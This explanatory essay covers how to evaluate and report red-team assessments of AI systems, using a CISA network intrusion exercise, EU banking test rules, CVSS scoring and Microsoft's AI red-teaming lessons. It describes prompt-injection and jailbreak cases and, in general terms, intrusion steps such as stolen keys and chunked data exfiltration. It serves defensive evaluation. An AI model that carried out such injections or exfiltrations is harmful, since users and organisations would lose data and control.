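# How to evaluate and report red-team assessments of AI systems

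## What a red-team assessment is and how its worth can be judged

A red team attacks an organisation's technology as an adversary would, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. A red-team assessment is one such exercise, limited in scope and time, together with the testers' report on it. When the target is an AI system, the testers may try to get a chatbot to produce instructions that its developer forbids, or to trick an automated assistant into sending a user's files to a stranger.

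The term "red team" comes from war games. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and commercial security firms followed. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity.

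Red teams now test most prominent AI models, and their reports inform decisions about release and regulation. It is less clear what makes a report good. Clever new attacks attract the most attention, but whether to rate an assessment by how many it contains depends on its purpose and on what its readers have to decide.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and red teams

A benchmark is a standardised test in which every system faces the same fixed set of tasks and receives a score. This makes results easy to compare, but it leaves no room to follow up on anything odd that turns up. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) see the main advantage of red teams as the freedom to pursue such findings, fit attacks to the particular system and look for its worst behaviour. Red-team results are harder to compare,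 however, because two teams rarely do the same thing.

Red teaming is harder to distinguish from penetration testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives several definitions of *penetration testing*. In the most common one, assessors work under specific constraints and try to get past a system's security features. NIST defines a *red team exercise* more broadly, as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise assesses the organisation as well as its machines. At a hospital, for example, penetration testers might try to break into the patient portal. A red team might try to stop the hospital from admitting patients by any route that works, including a phone call to the help desk, and would record whether anybody noticed. In practice the two overlap, and people in AI use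 "red teaming" for both, as well as for automated runs of thousands of prompts.

What a red-team assessment covers also depends on whether its target is a model or a system. An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model and everything around it in use, including input and output filters, tools the model can operate, data it can read, ordinary software, and the procedures people follow. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming tests only the model, although many failures start elsewhere. Microsoft's team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), likewise describes its task as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems.

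### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, drafts replies and can send messages. A filter screens incoming text, and a rule requires an employee to approve anything the assistant sends outside the firm.

That rule is a *control*, meaning any measure that should prevent, detect or limit an attack. One definition in NIST's *security control and privacy control* entry covers policies, procedures and organisational structures as well as technical devices, so a human approval step counts as much as a filter does. (AI researchers also use "control" for the ability to steer or halt a system, which is a different idea.)

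A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. For example, an employee might word a request so that the assistant writes a fraudulent email it would normally refuse to write. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. For example, an outsider might send the employee a message with hidden instructions, which the assistant obeys as if they came from the employee. According to NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this works because generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever controls the data can insert instructions. NIST calls this kind of attack indirect prompt injection and notes that the person harmed is often the model's own user.

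If the outsider's message does make the assistant forward a confidential contract, the message is an *exploit*, a working attack that makes a system do what its owner meant to prevent. The approval rule may have failed because the programmers applied it to new messages and forgot about forwarded ones. That omission would be the *root cause*, the condition that made the attack possible, as distinct from the steps the attacker took. NIST's *Root Cause Analysis* entry similarly refers to identifying the causes that underlie a set of risks. The testers write up the weakness as a *finding*, which includes the forwarded contract as evidence, the gap in the rule as the cause, a severity rating, and a proposal to extend the rule to forwarded mail.

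Even after the firm has done that, a busy employee may approve a message without reading it. This is *residual risk*, which NIST defines as the portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied.

### Four criteria

Early AI red teaming did little to settle how to judge a report. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly documented exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two of Anthropic's Claude models, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no consensus on the scope of red teaming, its structure or the criteria for assessing it. Some teams tested for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Some papers assumed an attacker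 who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the model's training.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers gave so little detail on their remedies that Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the problem. When the literature named a remedy, it was usually further training of the model, and rarely or never monitoring of inputs and outputs or a refusal to deploy. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". Their evidence covers practice up to 2024 and relies on what companies chose to disclose, so developers may have handled problems better than the public record shows.

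They also proposed that every report include, at minimum, the resources used, whether the activity met goals set in advance, the mitigation steps that followed, and any other evaluation of the same system. This list omits novelty and an account of why the controls failed, though a longer set of questions in the same paper covers the threshold of acceptable risk, who is in charge of each mitigation, and how to check that it works.

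A reader can put four questions of a similar kind to any assessment:

- Is the exploit new, or did people already know of it?
- Can the reader learn which control failed, and why?
- Where does the fix belong: in the model, a filter, a tool's permissions, ordinary software or a human procedure?
- What risk remains after the fix, and how do the testers know?

No official standard appears to rank these, and there may be no single right ranking, because reports have several kinds of reader. A researcher who studies how models fail may learn most from a new exploit. The engineer who has to repair the email assistant needs to know what caused the failure and where, and will not much care whether the attack has already been published. An executive deciding whether to launch has to accept or reject the remaining risk. A regulator has to check that decision against some threshold, and so needs evidence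 as well as a conclusion. Members of the public mostly want to know whether the remaining risk affects their own use of the product.

### The case for novelty

If a developer claims that no user can extract a certain kind of information from its system, one successful attack refutes the claim. We learn little if the developer had already allowed for that attack, but a new one proves the existence of a failure that nobody had suspected. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also describe how researchers made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI changed the product in response, which Feffer and colleagues consider a rare exception to a pattern of muted reactions.

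A developer can train a model against a published list of attacks until every attack on the list fails, without fixing the underlying weakness. A test that only replays the list will then find no problems, but real attackers aren't limited to the list. NIST notes that evaluations in general measure vulnerability at one moment, that they may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find, and that a new attack can change their conclusions.

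Testers who feel no pressure to look for new problems also tend to stay with the ones that are easy to find. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues discuss, testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because they could easily produce harmful outputs there, and they may have left harder areas untested.

### Why it makes a poor main measure

An attack's novelty depends on what people already knew, not on the system under test. An attack that still works after circulating for two years is, in one important respect, more worrying than a new one, because attackers already have it. Majumdar and colleagues note that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team that looks for original attacks may miss the ones most likely to happen.

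Counting new exploits also rewards the wrong work. Ten rewordings of the hidden instruction in the email example are ten exploits with one root cause, and a single change to the approval rule blocks them all. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red team should ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use, rather than compete to collect "gotcha" flags. They want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not caused new problems, and they call red teaming without these steps performative.

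Testers are also likely to keep finding new exploits. NIST judged in March 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt attacks, despite a growing number of proposed defences. One response it describes is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will misbehave when a malicious user interacts with it. For a system designed this way, another demonstration that the model can misbehave adds little information. The firm with the email assistant would learn more from testing whether the approval rule holds after the model has gone wrong. It would also want to know whether its filter fails when the model does, because NIST warns that detection systems built on language models may have failures that correlate with those of the models they monitor. A list of exploits will show this only if the testers report which controls each one got past.

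An outside reader who rates reports by novelty will often have to take the testers' word that an exploit is new, because its details are what a responsible tester has most reason to withhold. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 survey led to publication of specific examples. A developer, however, can usually say which kind of control failed and where it was fixed without revealing how to carry out the attack.

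Defining novelty as a new cause of failure, rather than a new wording, seems right and is a fair reply to some of these objections. But nobody can tell the two apart until the testers have explained why the control failed, so novelty in this sense depends on the second criterion and cannot replace it.

Novelty is least useful as a measure when a team finds nothing. By that standard the assessment has no value, though an optimistic reader may take it to show that the system is safe. Bengio and colleagues write that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, because flaws frequently escape detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources. If three hundred independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tries ten thousand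 times could expect about a hundred successes. That bound holds only for attacks of the kind the testers tried.

Bengio and colleagues report that research has cast doubt on whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results, so repeating the exercise may not settle the matter. The team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model can each change the outcome significantly. Newer guidelines address some of these difficulties. The same doubts apply to numerical results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from qualitative accounts of weaknesses towards attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Whether a team reports a rate, a striking exploit or no findings, readers need to know who attacked the system, with what access, for how long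 and how many times before they can judge the remaining risk.

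## A conventional security assessment by CISA

Security testers outside AI have had longer to settle what a report should contain, but the public rarely sees their reports, because an honest report on a real network also shows how to attack it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), however, attacks American organisations at their request and sometimes publishes an account without naming the target. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes one such assessment, at an organisation that runs unspecified critical infrastructure, a term for services such as power, water and transport.

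The test lasted about three months, and the team began with no inside knowledge of the organisation's technology. In Phase I, the team tried to get into the network, stay there unnoticed and reach the organisation's sensitive business systems. In Phase II, it deliberately made its activity easy to detect, to see whether anyone would respond. A few employees, known as trusted agents, knew about the exercise, chose targets and acted as go-betweens.

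### From a leftover back door to the monitoring dashboards

The team first tried phishing. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees who were likely to deal with outsiders, and one employee ran two malicious files. A security product the team had not known about stopped both files and raised an alert, but nobody read it.

Next the team scanned the organisation's public internet addresses with widely available tools. It found an old, unpatched service with a publicly known flaw. On the same web server it found a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands on the machine, and used it to get in. The defenders had not known the web shell was there. The trusted agents thought it was probably left over from the organisation's vulnerability disclosure programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them.

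The web server was in an outer network for internet-facing machines, and no adequate firewall separated that network from the internal one. The account that ran the web server had more privileges than it needed, so the team could take full control of the machine. From there it could read a shared file store with the home directories of hundreds of users. Such a store normally denies full rights to a remote administrator, but the organisation had switched off this protection to accommodate several old systems. The team collected 61 private keys, which work like passwords for logging in to servers, and a plain-text file of login details. Some of the keys belonged to two accounts with full control over hundreds of servers.

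Within a week the team had gained lasting access to four Linux servers. After about two weeks it had taken over a domain controller, the server that checks the identity of users and machines in a Windows network, and could move to almost any Windows computer in the organisation.

The team's last targets were the networks that held operational technology, the devices that monitor and run physical equipment. The team never found a route to the devices, but it reached a database that collects their readings and feeds the dashboards the organisation uses to make decisions. CISA concluded that the team could have tampered with that data. The team also opened a status and alarm screen, but went no further because little time remained. A real intruder would not have had this deadline, so the team's failure to reach the devices is only weak evidence that an intruder could not.

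### What the defenders caught and missed

The results on detection need careful reading because CISA alerted the defenders during the test. The red team considered its way in so dangerous that CISA officially notified the organisation of it. The defenders then took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and a week later they declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. They delayed its access to many sensitive systems, but it still reached some of them. Eventually the red team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw.

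The access the team gained after that agreement therefore shows how far an intruder could get unopposed, but not that the defenders would have failed to stop one. The defenders had a head start in the earlier detections, so CISA seems generous in counting the detection of the initial compromise among the organisation's strengths.

Once they were looking, the defenders did some things well. They studied network traffic records and noticed that someone was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. This led them to a compromised management server that gave access to several sensitive systems. Shutting down that server in a real attack would have interrupted hundreds of systems.

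The defenders missed most of the attack on the Windows systems, including the forging of login credentials. The organisation relied on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual machines for malicious activity, but it caught only a few of the red team's programs. Some old machines had no EDR, and the team stayed on them undetected for months.

Phase II consisted of 13 staged events. In one, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, but a proxy server probably blocked it. The team then succeeded in sending the same data in 100-megabyte blocks. The organisation cut off the receiving address hours later. In another event, nine employees saw what looked like ransomware on their screens. Two reported it, five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working.

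The organisation had an alert for new administrator accounts, but it was switched off, so nobody noticed when the team created some. After the trusted agents and the team discovered this, the organisation switched the alert on, the team repeated the action, and the trusted agents supplied a screenshot of the alert. This was a small *retest*, a repeat of the attack after a fix. A retest should also include variants of the attack, because in the data transfer a control stopped one large file but not ten smaller ones.

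CISA acknowledges that its team could not see all of the organisation's responses in Phase II and had no neutral group to help assess them. Where the record shows no response, the organisation may have responded without anyone reporting it.

### Which controls failed and who should repair them

CISA paired each of its main findings with a recommendation for network defenders, the people who run and protect networks. It gave software manufacturers a separate list of recommendations.

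| What failed | Why | Main remedy | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the outer and internal networks | No adequate firewall between them | Divide the network by sensitivity; add firewalls and intrusion prevention | Network defenders |
| Network monitoring | Too much reliance on EDR and lists of known threats; unread alerts | Record what normal traffic looks like and tune alerts to depart from it | Network defenders |
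| Monitoring of old machines | No EDR on them | Install it | Network defenders |
| Server and account settings | Unsafe defaults, exceptions for old systems, excess privileges | Restore safe settings; grant only necessary privileges | Network defenders; manufacturers, for safer defaults |
| Identity management | No central system for Linux accounts; poor monitoring of Windows accounts | Monitor who uses what, from where and when | Network defenders |
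| Keys and passwords | Keys without passwords; passwords in plain text | Encrypt keys, search shared files for passwords, train staff | Network defenders |
| Updating of software | Management accepted the risk | Update it or make its configuration safer | Network defenders |

The entry on updating does not show that an attempted fix failed. The organisation's own security team had warned management about the outdated software on the web server, and management had accepted the risk. The security team then set up the disclosure programme, and a participant used the flaw to break in. The break-in helped persuade management to support a fix, and the security team put a web application firewall, which filters malicious requests, in front of the server. But they left it in monitoring mode, so it recorded attacks without blocking them. CISA found that the security team either had no process for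 testing whether such a fix worked or did not carry it out properly.

The security team, an outside volunteer and CISA's red team each identified the flaw in turn. But management misjudged how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do, and nobody tested the eventual fix.

CISA openly identifies this managerial cause, but the remedy it lists is to keep software up to date. It does not recommend changing how managers accept risks. Its wider advice does include investing in staff and technology, and it may have told the organisation more in private.

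### The four criteria applied

The assessment involved very little that was new. The team got in by combining a published flaw with a program someone else had left behind, and most of the later steps exploited poor settings with publicly or commercially available tools. CISA labels the steps with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, so nearly everything in the account was already on record. The team did show some skill, though none of the main recommendations depends on it. For example, the team used a different method to keep its access to each of the four Linux servers, so that the discovery of one would be less likely to expose the others.

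The report is much stronger on why controls failed. A reader can follow the attack from the web server to the dashboards and see at each step what should have stopped it. CISA also records controls that worked, which many accounts of successful attacks omit. The team tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts and failed on all of them, because the organisation had a strong password policy. Administrators also had separate accounts for routine work, which made it harder for the team to gain their privileges.

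CISA also identifies where most fixes should be made. Some are changes to the organisation's network, its settings or its routine for reading alerts. Others are the responsibility of software manufacturers, because CISA considers insecure software the root cause of many of the flaws. It asks manufacturers to eliminate default passwords, require multifactor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password) for privileged users, and design products so that the failure of one control does not compromise the whole system.

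The report is weakest on residual risk. CISA does not say which repairs the organisation made or, apart from the one alert, whether they worked, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the same attack would succeed today. This may be unavoidable in a public document meant mainly for other organisations, but a manager or regulator would need a further report.

### What the rules require of a report

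NIST's older *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) also sets out what testers should deliver. A penetration test generally ends with a report that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and explains how to reduce it. The guide puts little emphasis on original attacks. It tells testers to reproduce the most likely and most damaging ones, and notes that most of the weaknesses they exploit fall into known categories, such as misconfigured settings and software that does not check its input. When testers try to deceive employees, they should record both the tactics that worked and those that failed, and the organisation should not use the results to single out individuals.

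European rules for banks go into more detail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant institutions to undergo "threat-led" penetration tests at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). In these tests, a red team imitates attackers that intelligence indicates are a genuine threat (European Central Bank [ECB], 2025). The ECB has adopted the TIBER-EU framework for these tests, and its guidance covers the documents written after a test.

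The red team writes the main technical report. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), it must describe:

- the attack paths and techniques that failed as well as those that succeeded
- any help it received from the bank when it could not advance alone
- the criticality of each finding, how the compromise happened and what its real impact would have been
- the root causes of successful attacks, with people and processes considered as well as technology
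- the remedies and their priority, with those for root causes separate from those for individual findings.

The ECB also asks how skilled an attacker needed to be. A team might imitate a hostile state and find that a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools would have done just as well. This is bad news for the bank because far more people could carry out the attack.

Testers must also list anything they may have left on the bank's systems, so that the bank can remove it. In CISA's case, the defenders might have deleted the web shell long before the red team found it if the earlier volunteer had given them such a list.

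The root-cause analysis at this stage is provisional. The bank's defenders write their own report and go through the attack with the testers in a replay exercise, where they can correct the analysis. This seems wise, since the testers may not know why the bank arranged its systems as it did.

The bank then writes a repair plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) calls for the plan to give, for every vulnerability, a root cause, a proposed remedy with its priority, a responsible person or department, and an expected completion date. The bank must also state the risk of doing nothing and, where relevant, the risk that the remedy creates. One person at management level is responsible for the whole plan. The ECB wants the bank to repair the underlying process as well as the particular fault. If testers find unpatched machines, for example, the bank should patch them and find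 out why its patching routine missed them.

### Severity scores and what they leave out

A report with dozens of findings needs a way to rank them, and many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws in software, hardware or firmware from 0 to 10. FIRST, the American non-profit that owns the system, released version 4.0 in November 2023.

The core of the system is the base score, which combines two sets of measures that FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) calls *exploitability* and *impact*. The exploitability measures cover whether an attacker can attack the machine over the internet or needs physical access to it, whether they have to get around built-in protections, whether the attack needs special conditions, what privileges they need beforehand and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The impact measures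 cover the damage a successful attack does to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems. A flaw scores near the top if anyone on the internet can exploit it without a login and gain full control of the machine. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more as critical.

The number is less like a physical measurement than it looks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how a group of volunteers built the scale. The full set of measures allows about 15 million combinations of values, which the volunteers sorted into 270 groups. Experts compared the severity of these groups with one another, and an algorithm also used to rank chess players from their game results turned the comparisons into a ranking. Five of the volunteers marked where they thought the boundaries between low, medium,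 high and critical should fall, and their answers were averaged. The volunteers then compressed the ranking into the 101 available scores, with small adjustments for differences within each group.

A flaw's score reflects roughly where experts would rank that type of flaw. A flaw that scores 8 is therefore not twice as severe as one that scores 4, and neither number is a probability or an expected loss.

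An organisation's risk from a flaw depends on facts that the base score excludes. Suppose two firms run the same unpatched service. One runs it on an isolated server that holds no sensitive data, while the other runs it on a server with an open route to its internal network, as the organisation CISA assessed did. The flaw has the same base score at both firms because analysts assume a reasonable worst case across all users. FIRST states that nobody should use this score alone to assess risk.

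Users can refine the score with *threat* measures, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and *environmental* measures, such as how important the system is and what else protects it. FIRST considers the result much closer to risk, but users have to supply these facts themselves. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides only base measures, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". When a supplier withholds all details of a flaw, NVD assumes the worst and assigns 10.0, so the highest score sometimes reflects missing information. Even a fully refined score leaves out financial losses, the number of customers affected and regulatory duties.

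Another limit of CVSS is that it only scores flaws in products. In CISA's assessment, unread alerts and a manager's decision to tolerate a risk both helped the attack succeed, but neither has a CVSS score. The ECB tells testers to consider more than CVSS, including where the weakness is, how close it is to a critical system, and what further compromise it could lead to.

### Findings that explain why

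*From Findings to Fixes* (2026), by the security company SpecterOps, compares two ways to write up the same event. The shallow version records that the red team took an administrator's login details from an office computer and used a linked account to enter the firm's cloud systems. The better version explains that the firm had given powerful cloud roles to accounts controlled by its office network, so anyone who took over that network could also take over the cloud. It also describes what an attacker could do with that access and what the testers did.

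The same distinction applies to the keys in CISA's case. "The team copied 61 private keys from a shared file store" describes what happened. A firm that read only this might replace the keys, and the next intruder could copy the new ones. The team could copy the keys because the organisation had switched off a default protection to support old systems, and staff kept unprotected keys in the store. Fixing these problems would also stop intruders who use other tools.

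SpecterOps recommends three factors for deciding what to repair first:

- *Impact*: what an attacker could achieve by this route, such as access to customer data or disruption of the business.
- *Detection coverage*: whether the defenders would see the attack. SpecterOps gives the highest priority to routes that are both exploitable and invisible.
- *Difficulty of the fix*: whether it takes a change of settings or a redesign. An easy repair to a serious weakness should not wait for the harder ones.

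On this reasoning, the disabled alert in CISA's case deserved immediate attention, because leaving it off hid the creation of powerful accounts and turning it on would be easy. Separating the networks was at least as important but would probably take far longer, so the organisation would need better monitoring in the meantime. A CVSS score would not reflect these priorities, because it doesn't account for how much of the attack the defenders could see or how much work the repairs would take.

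SpecterOps also wants firms to prioritize weaknesses that testers have exploited over theoretical ones. This has some merit, since the managers in CISA's case ignored a warning but acted after a break-in. However, a team with a deadline exploits only what it has time to reach, so strictly prioritizing proven damage would push the unexplored alarm screen down the list. The ECB guards against this by asking testers to work out what they could have done next with more time. A sensible report would include both what testers did and what they could have done, and clearly distinguish the two.

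SpecterOps sells red-team assessments, and the article's author, Russel Van Tuyl, leads the consultants who deliver its services. His argument that each assessment makes the next one more valuable also promotes the company's services. The article's emphasis on root causes has better support, because the ECB, which doesn't sell assessments, asks for the same thing.

### Where conventional practice falls short

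Good reporting rules do not ensure that anyone learns from the reports. CISA says its teams gain access to the central Windows directory in most of their assessments and rarely find defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. Even a large infrastructure organisation with mature security failed to detect the red team at any stage of a 2022 test, including when the team tried to provoke a response (CISA, 2023). When many organisations share the same weakness, reporting it to each of them separately may be the wrong remedy, which is a good argument for CISA's appeal to manufacturers.

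Risk acceptance is harder to deal with. The ECB lets a bank leave a weakness in place if the risk is within its tolerance or the repair would cost far more than it is worth, provided the bank justifies the decision. Some such rule is necessary because no organisation can repair everything and some repairs disrupt important services. But a written justification can rest on a mistaken estimate, as the decision about the web server evidently did. SpecterOps warns that organisations which accept risks they do not fully understand tend to meet the same problems again, in the next test or in a real attack. It offers no figures, though CISA's case fits the pattern. It advises telling executives what an attacker could do to the business rather than how the attack works. The managers might have chosen differently if they had heard that an old web service could lead an intruder to their monitoring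 dashboards.

Retesting is also not routine. SpecterOps says that most organisations never check whether their new alerts work, though it again gives no figures. It adds that some wait until the next full assessment to find out whether earlier fixes have held. The ECB's list of what a remediation plan must contain includes a completion date for each remedy but no retest. Under those requirements, the firewall in monitoring mode could have counted as a completed remedy.

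Even a thorough retest shows only the state of the system on the day of the test. NIST nevertheless considers that an annual penetration test may be enough, because such tests are expensive and can disrupt live systems, and it suggests cheaper automated scans in between. DORA allows an interval of three years, in which a bank may replace much of its software and many of its staff. People disagree about how far these norms apply to AI, but even for conventional systems they don't solve the problem of results going out of date. CISA recommends that organisations keep testing their controls, in live use and at scale, against the techniques in its report. This would reveal an alert that someone had switched off again, but not a weakness that the red team never reached.

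## Microsoft's red teaming of 100 generative AI products

Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018 out of its existing red teams. At first, the team looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. In January 2025 it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which covers its work since 2021. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The paper condenses dozens of operations into eight lessons and five short case studies, while CISA's report follows a single attack from start to finish.

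Most of the products were more than a bare model. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, 45 per cent were apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent "copilots", or AI assistants. In 2021 the team mainly tested the security of applications. Since then it has increasingly tested for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech and content about self-harm.

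### What an experience report can show

The team does not explain how it chose the products. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the red team now tests novel, high-impact technologies, and product teams also assess their own work. If a similar rule applied earlier, the 100 products were not typical of what Microsoft was building.

The team explains how it decides what to test within a product. It starts from the harm that could follow in real use and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The choice of tests depends partly on what the system can do. For example, a small model that cannot read an encoded message does not need testing with encoded attacks. The choice also depends on what people will use the system for, since the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

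An account like this can establish that a kind of failure occurs in real products, but it cannot show how often. The team does not say how many weaknesses it found, how severe they were or what share were fixed. The authors, who all work for Microsoft, selected the five cases. Their claim that basic techniques "often" work as well as sophisticated ones is the judgement of experienced testers, and they give no counts that readers could use to check it.

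### How the team records an attack

The team describes every attack under the same headings:

- *System*: the model or application under test.
- *Actor*: the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures*: the broad stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the steps needed to reproduce it. Where possible, the team labels these with entries from MITRE ATT&CK and from ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI.
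- *Weakness*: the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
- *Impact*: the harm that results.

In the team's example, a scammer (the actor) uses prompt injection to make an email-summarising assistant (the system) show its user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in distinguishing instructions from data. The impact depends on what the link does; it might steal data, for example.

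The weakness entry is therefore the place to record which control failed. If it is vague, the rest of the record may help someone repeat the attack but will not help an engineer prevent it. The quality of this entry varies considerably across the five case studies. One cites a numbered item in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, three list "insufficient" or "improper" safety training, and the last gives only "model bias". "Insufficient safety training" means little more than that the attack worked. It leaves open whether the right remedy was better training, an output filter or a narrower product.

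The scheme also has no heading for a retest or for residual risk. The team notes on its diagram that a weakness may need more than one mitigation, but the case studies have no separate entry for mitigations. This is partly because Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams develop the mitigations.

### An outdated video component

One case study covers an application that used generative AI to process videos. The team examined the services behind it and found an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video and audio. This version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. The server can often reach internal machines that outsiders cannot, so its replies may reveal information about them. An attacker could exploit the flaw by uploading a specially made video file, potentially reaching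 internal resources and gaining further privileges.

The attack exploited a well-known type of flaw, and the same component would have been just as vulnerable in a video service with no AI. The routine for keeping software up to date had failed. The component probably also had more network access than it needed, since the developers isolated it afterwards.

They fixed the problem by installing a secure version of FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. Retraining the AI model would not have helped, because the flaw was in ordinary software. The isolation may be more valuable than the update, because it should also limit the damage from any flaw found in FFmpeg later.

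It is less clear what problems remained, because the team reports no retest and does not explain why the application was still using an old version. The ECB's guidance for banks would require that explanation, since the same lapse could have left outdated components in other products.

### A user in distress

In another case study, the testers posed as chatbot users in distress, such as one who had lost a loved one and one who expressed an intention to self-harm. None of these users was attacking the system. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone works to obtain it, though most safety research assumes an adversary.

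The testers needed no new technique, since anyone can have such a conversation, but the kind of harm was new and they had no settled standard for it. They were still writing guidelines with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines would give testers scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and a list of potential harms by severity.

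The team records the weakness as "Improper LLM safety training" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind most chatbots), but its own discussion of such harms gives reasons to doubt that diagnosis. After one harmful reply, testers may not know how likely the model is to give another, why it gave this one, or whether everybody would agree that it was harmful. They can estimate the likelihood by repeating the test. In a separate study of gender bias, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. But repeating the test does not show why the model gave a harmful reply. The training may have been poor, the product may have lacked a filter for signs of suicidal intent or a way to refer someone to a human, or several of these may be true.

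It was therefore unsettled where the problem should be fixed. The team does not report a fix, a retest, or how the chatbots replied.

A later Microsoft policy on what it calls sensitive interactions suggests that the remedy needs safeguards in several parts of a product. The policy requires developers to prevent the system from behaving too much like a person and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Its safeguards include standing instructions to the model, filters, prepared responses to talk of suicide, age limits and parental controls. Microsoft does not link the policy to this case study and gives no figures on whether distressed users now fare better. It is still discussing with outside partners how to measure the safeguards' effect, so the residual risk is hard to state.

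### Simple attacks and unfamiliar harms

Much academic work on attacking AI uses gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. These attacks can be powerful, but they take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not offer. Microsoft's team found that simpler methods often work as well or better. For example, one model that could interpret images usually refused a typed request for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image.

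The team also cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been designed to deceive an automated phishing detector. Their makers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Similarly, manually written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than text strings generated by gradient methods.

This supports Majumdar and colleagues' point about the simplicity of real attacks. However, the team wrote that jailbreaking most models "currently" (around the end of 2024) took few resources. We may learn much less from a simple attack on a system whose developer has since trained against that attack.

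Testers should also target the whole system, not only the model. In one operation, the team chained several handwritten prompt injections and extracted private user data through code that the system had generated. A test of the model alone could have missed this, because the damage depended on what the application let the model do.

Another lesson gives better support for the claim that red teaming finds something new, at least new kinds of harm. Benchmarks can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, so they can miss harms that arise from new abilities. To explore whether a persuasive model could run scams, the team connected one to speech recognition and speech generation software and built an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. This was a proof of concept, and the team reports no trial of how many people it would fool, but it showed a possible misuse that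 a standard benchmark might not have covered. Red teams can pass such discoveries on to the people who write benchmarks, and at Microsoft separate teams run the standard tests.

### Breaking, fixing and the attacker's cost

The team does not expect the work of securing AI ever to be finished. It notes that researchers have shown, in theory and in experiments, that for any output a language model has some chance of producing, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find but cannot eliminate it.

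Developers can still make systems harder to attack. In a *break-fix cycle*, a red team attacks the system, the developers fix the problems it found, and they repeat this until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used such cycles on Phi-3, its family of language models. A single round is less reliable, partly because a fix can introduce a new problem that only the next round will reveal. The team thinks that purple teaming, which combines attack and defence work continuously, may make attacks harder still.

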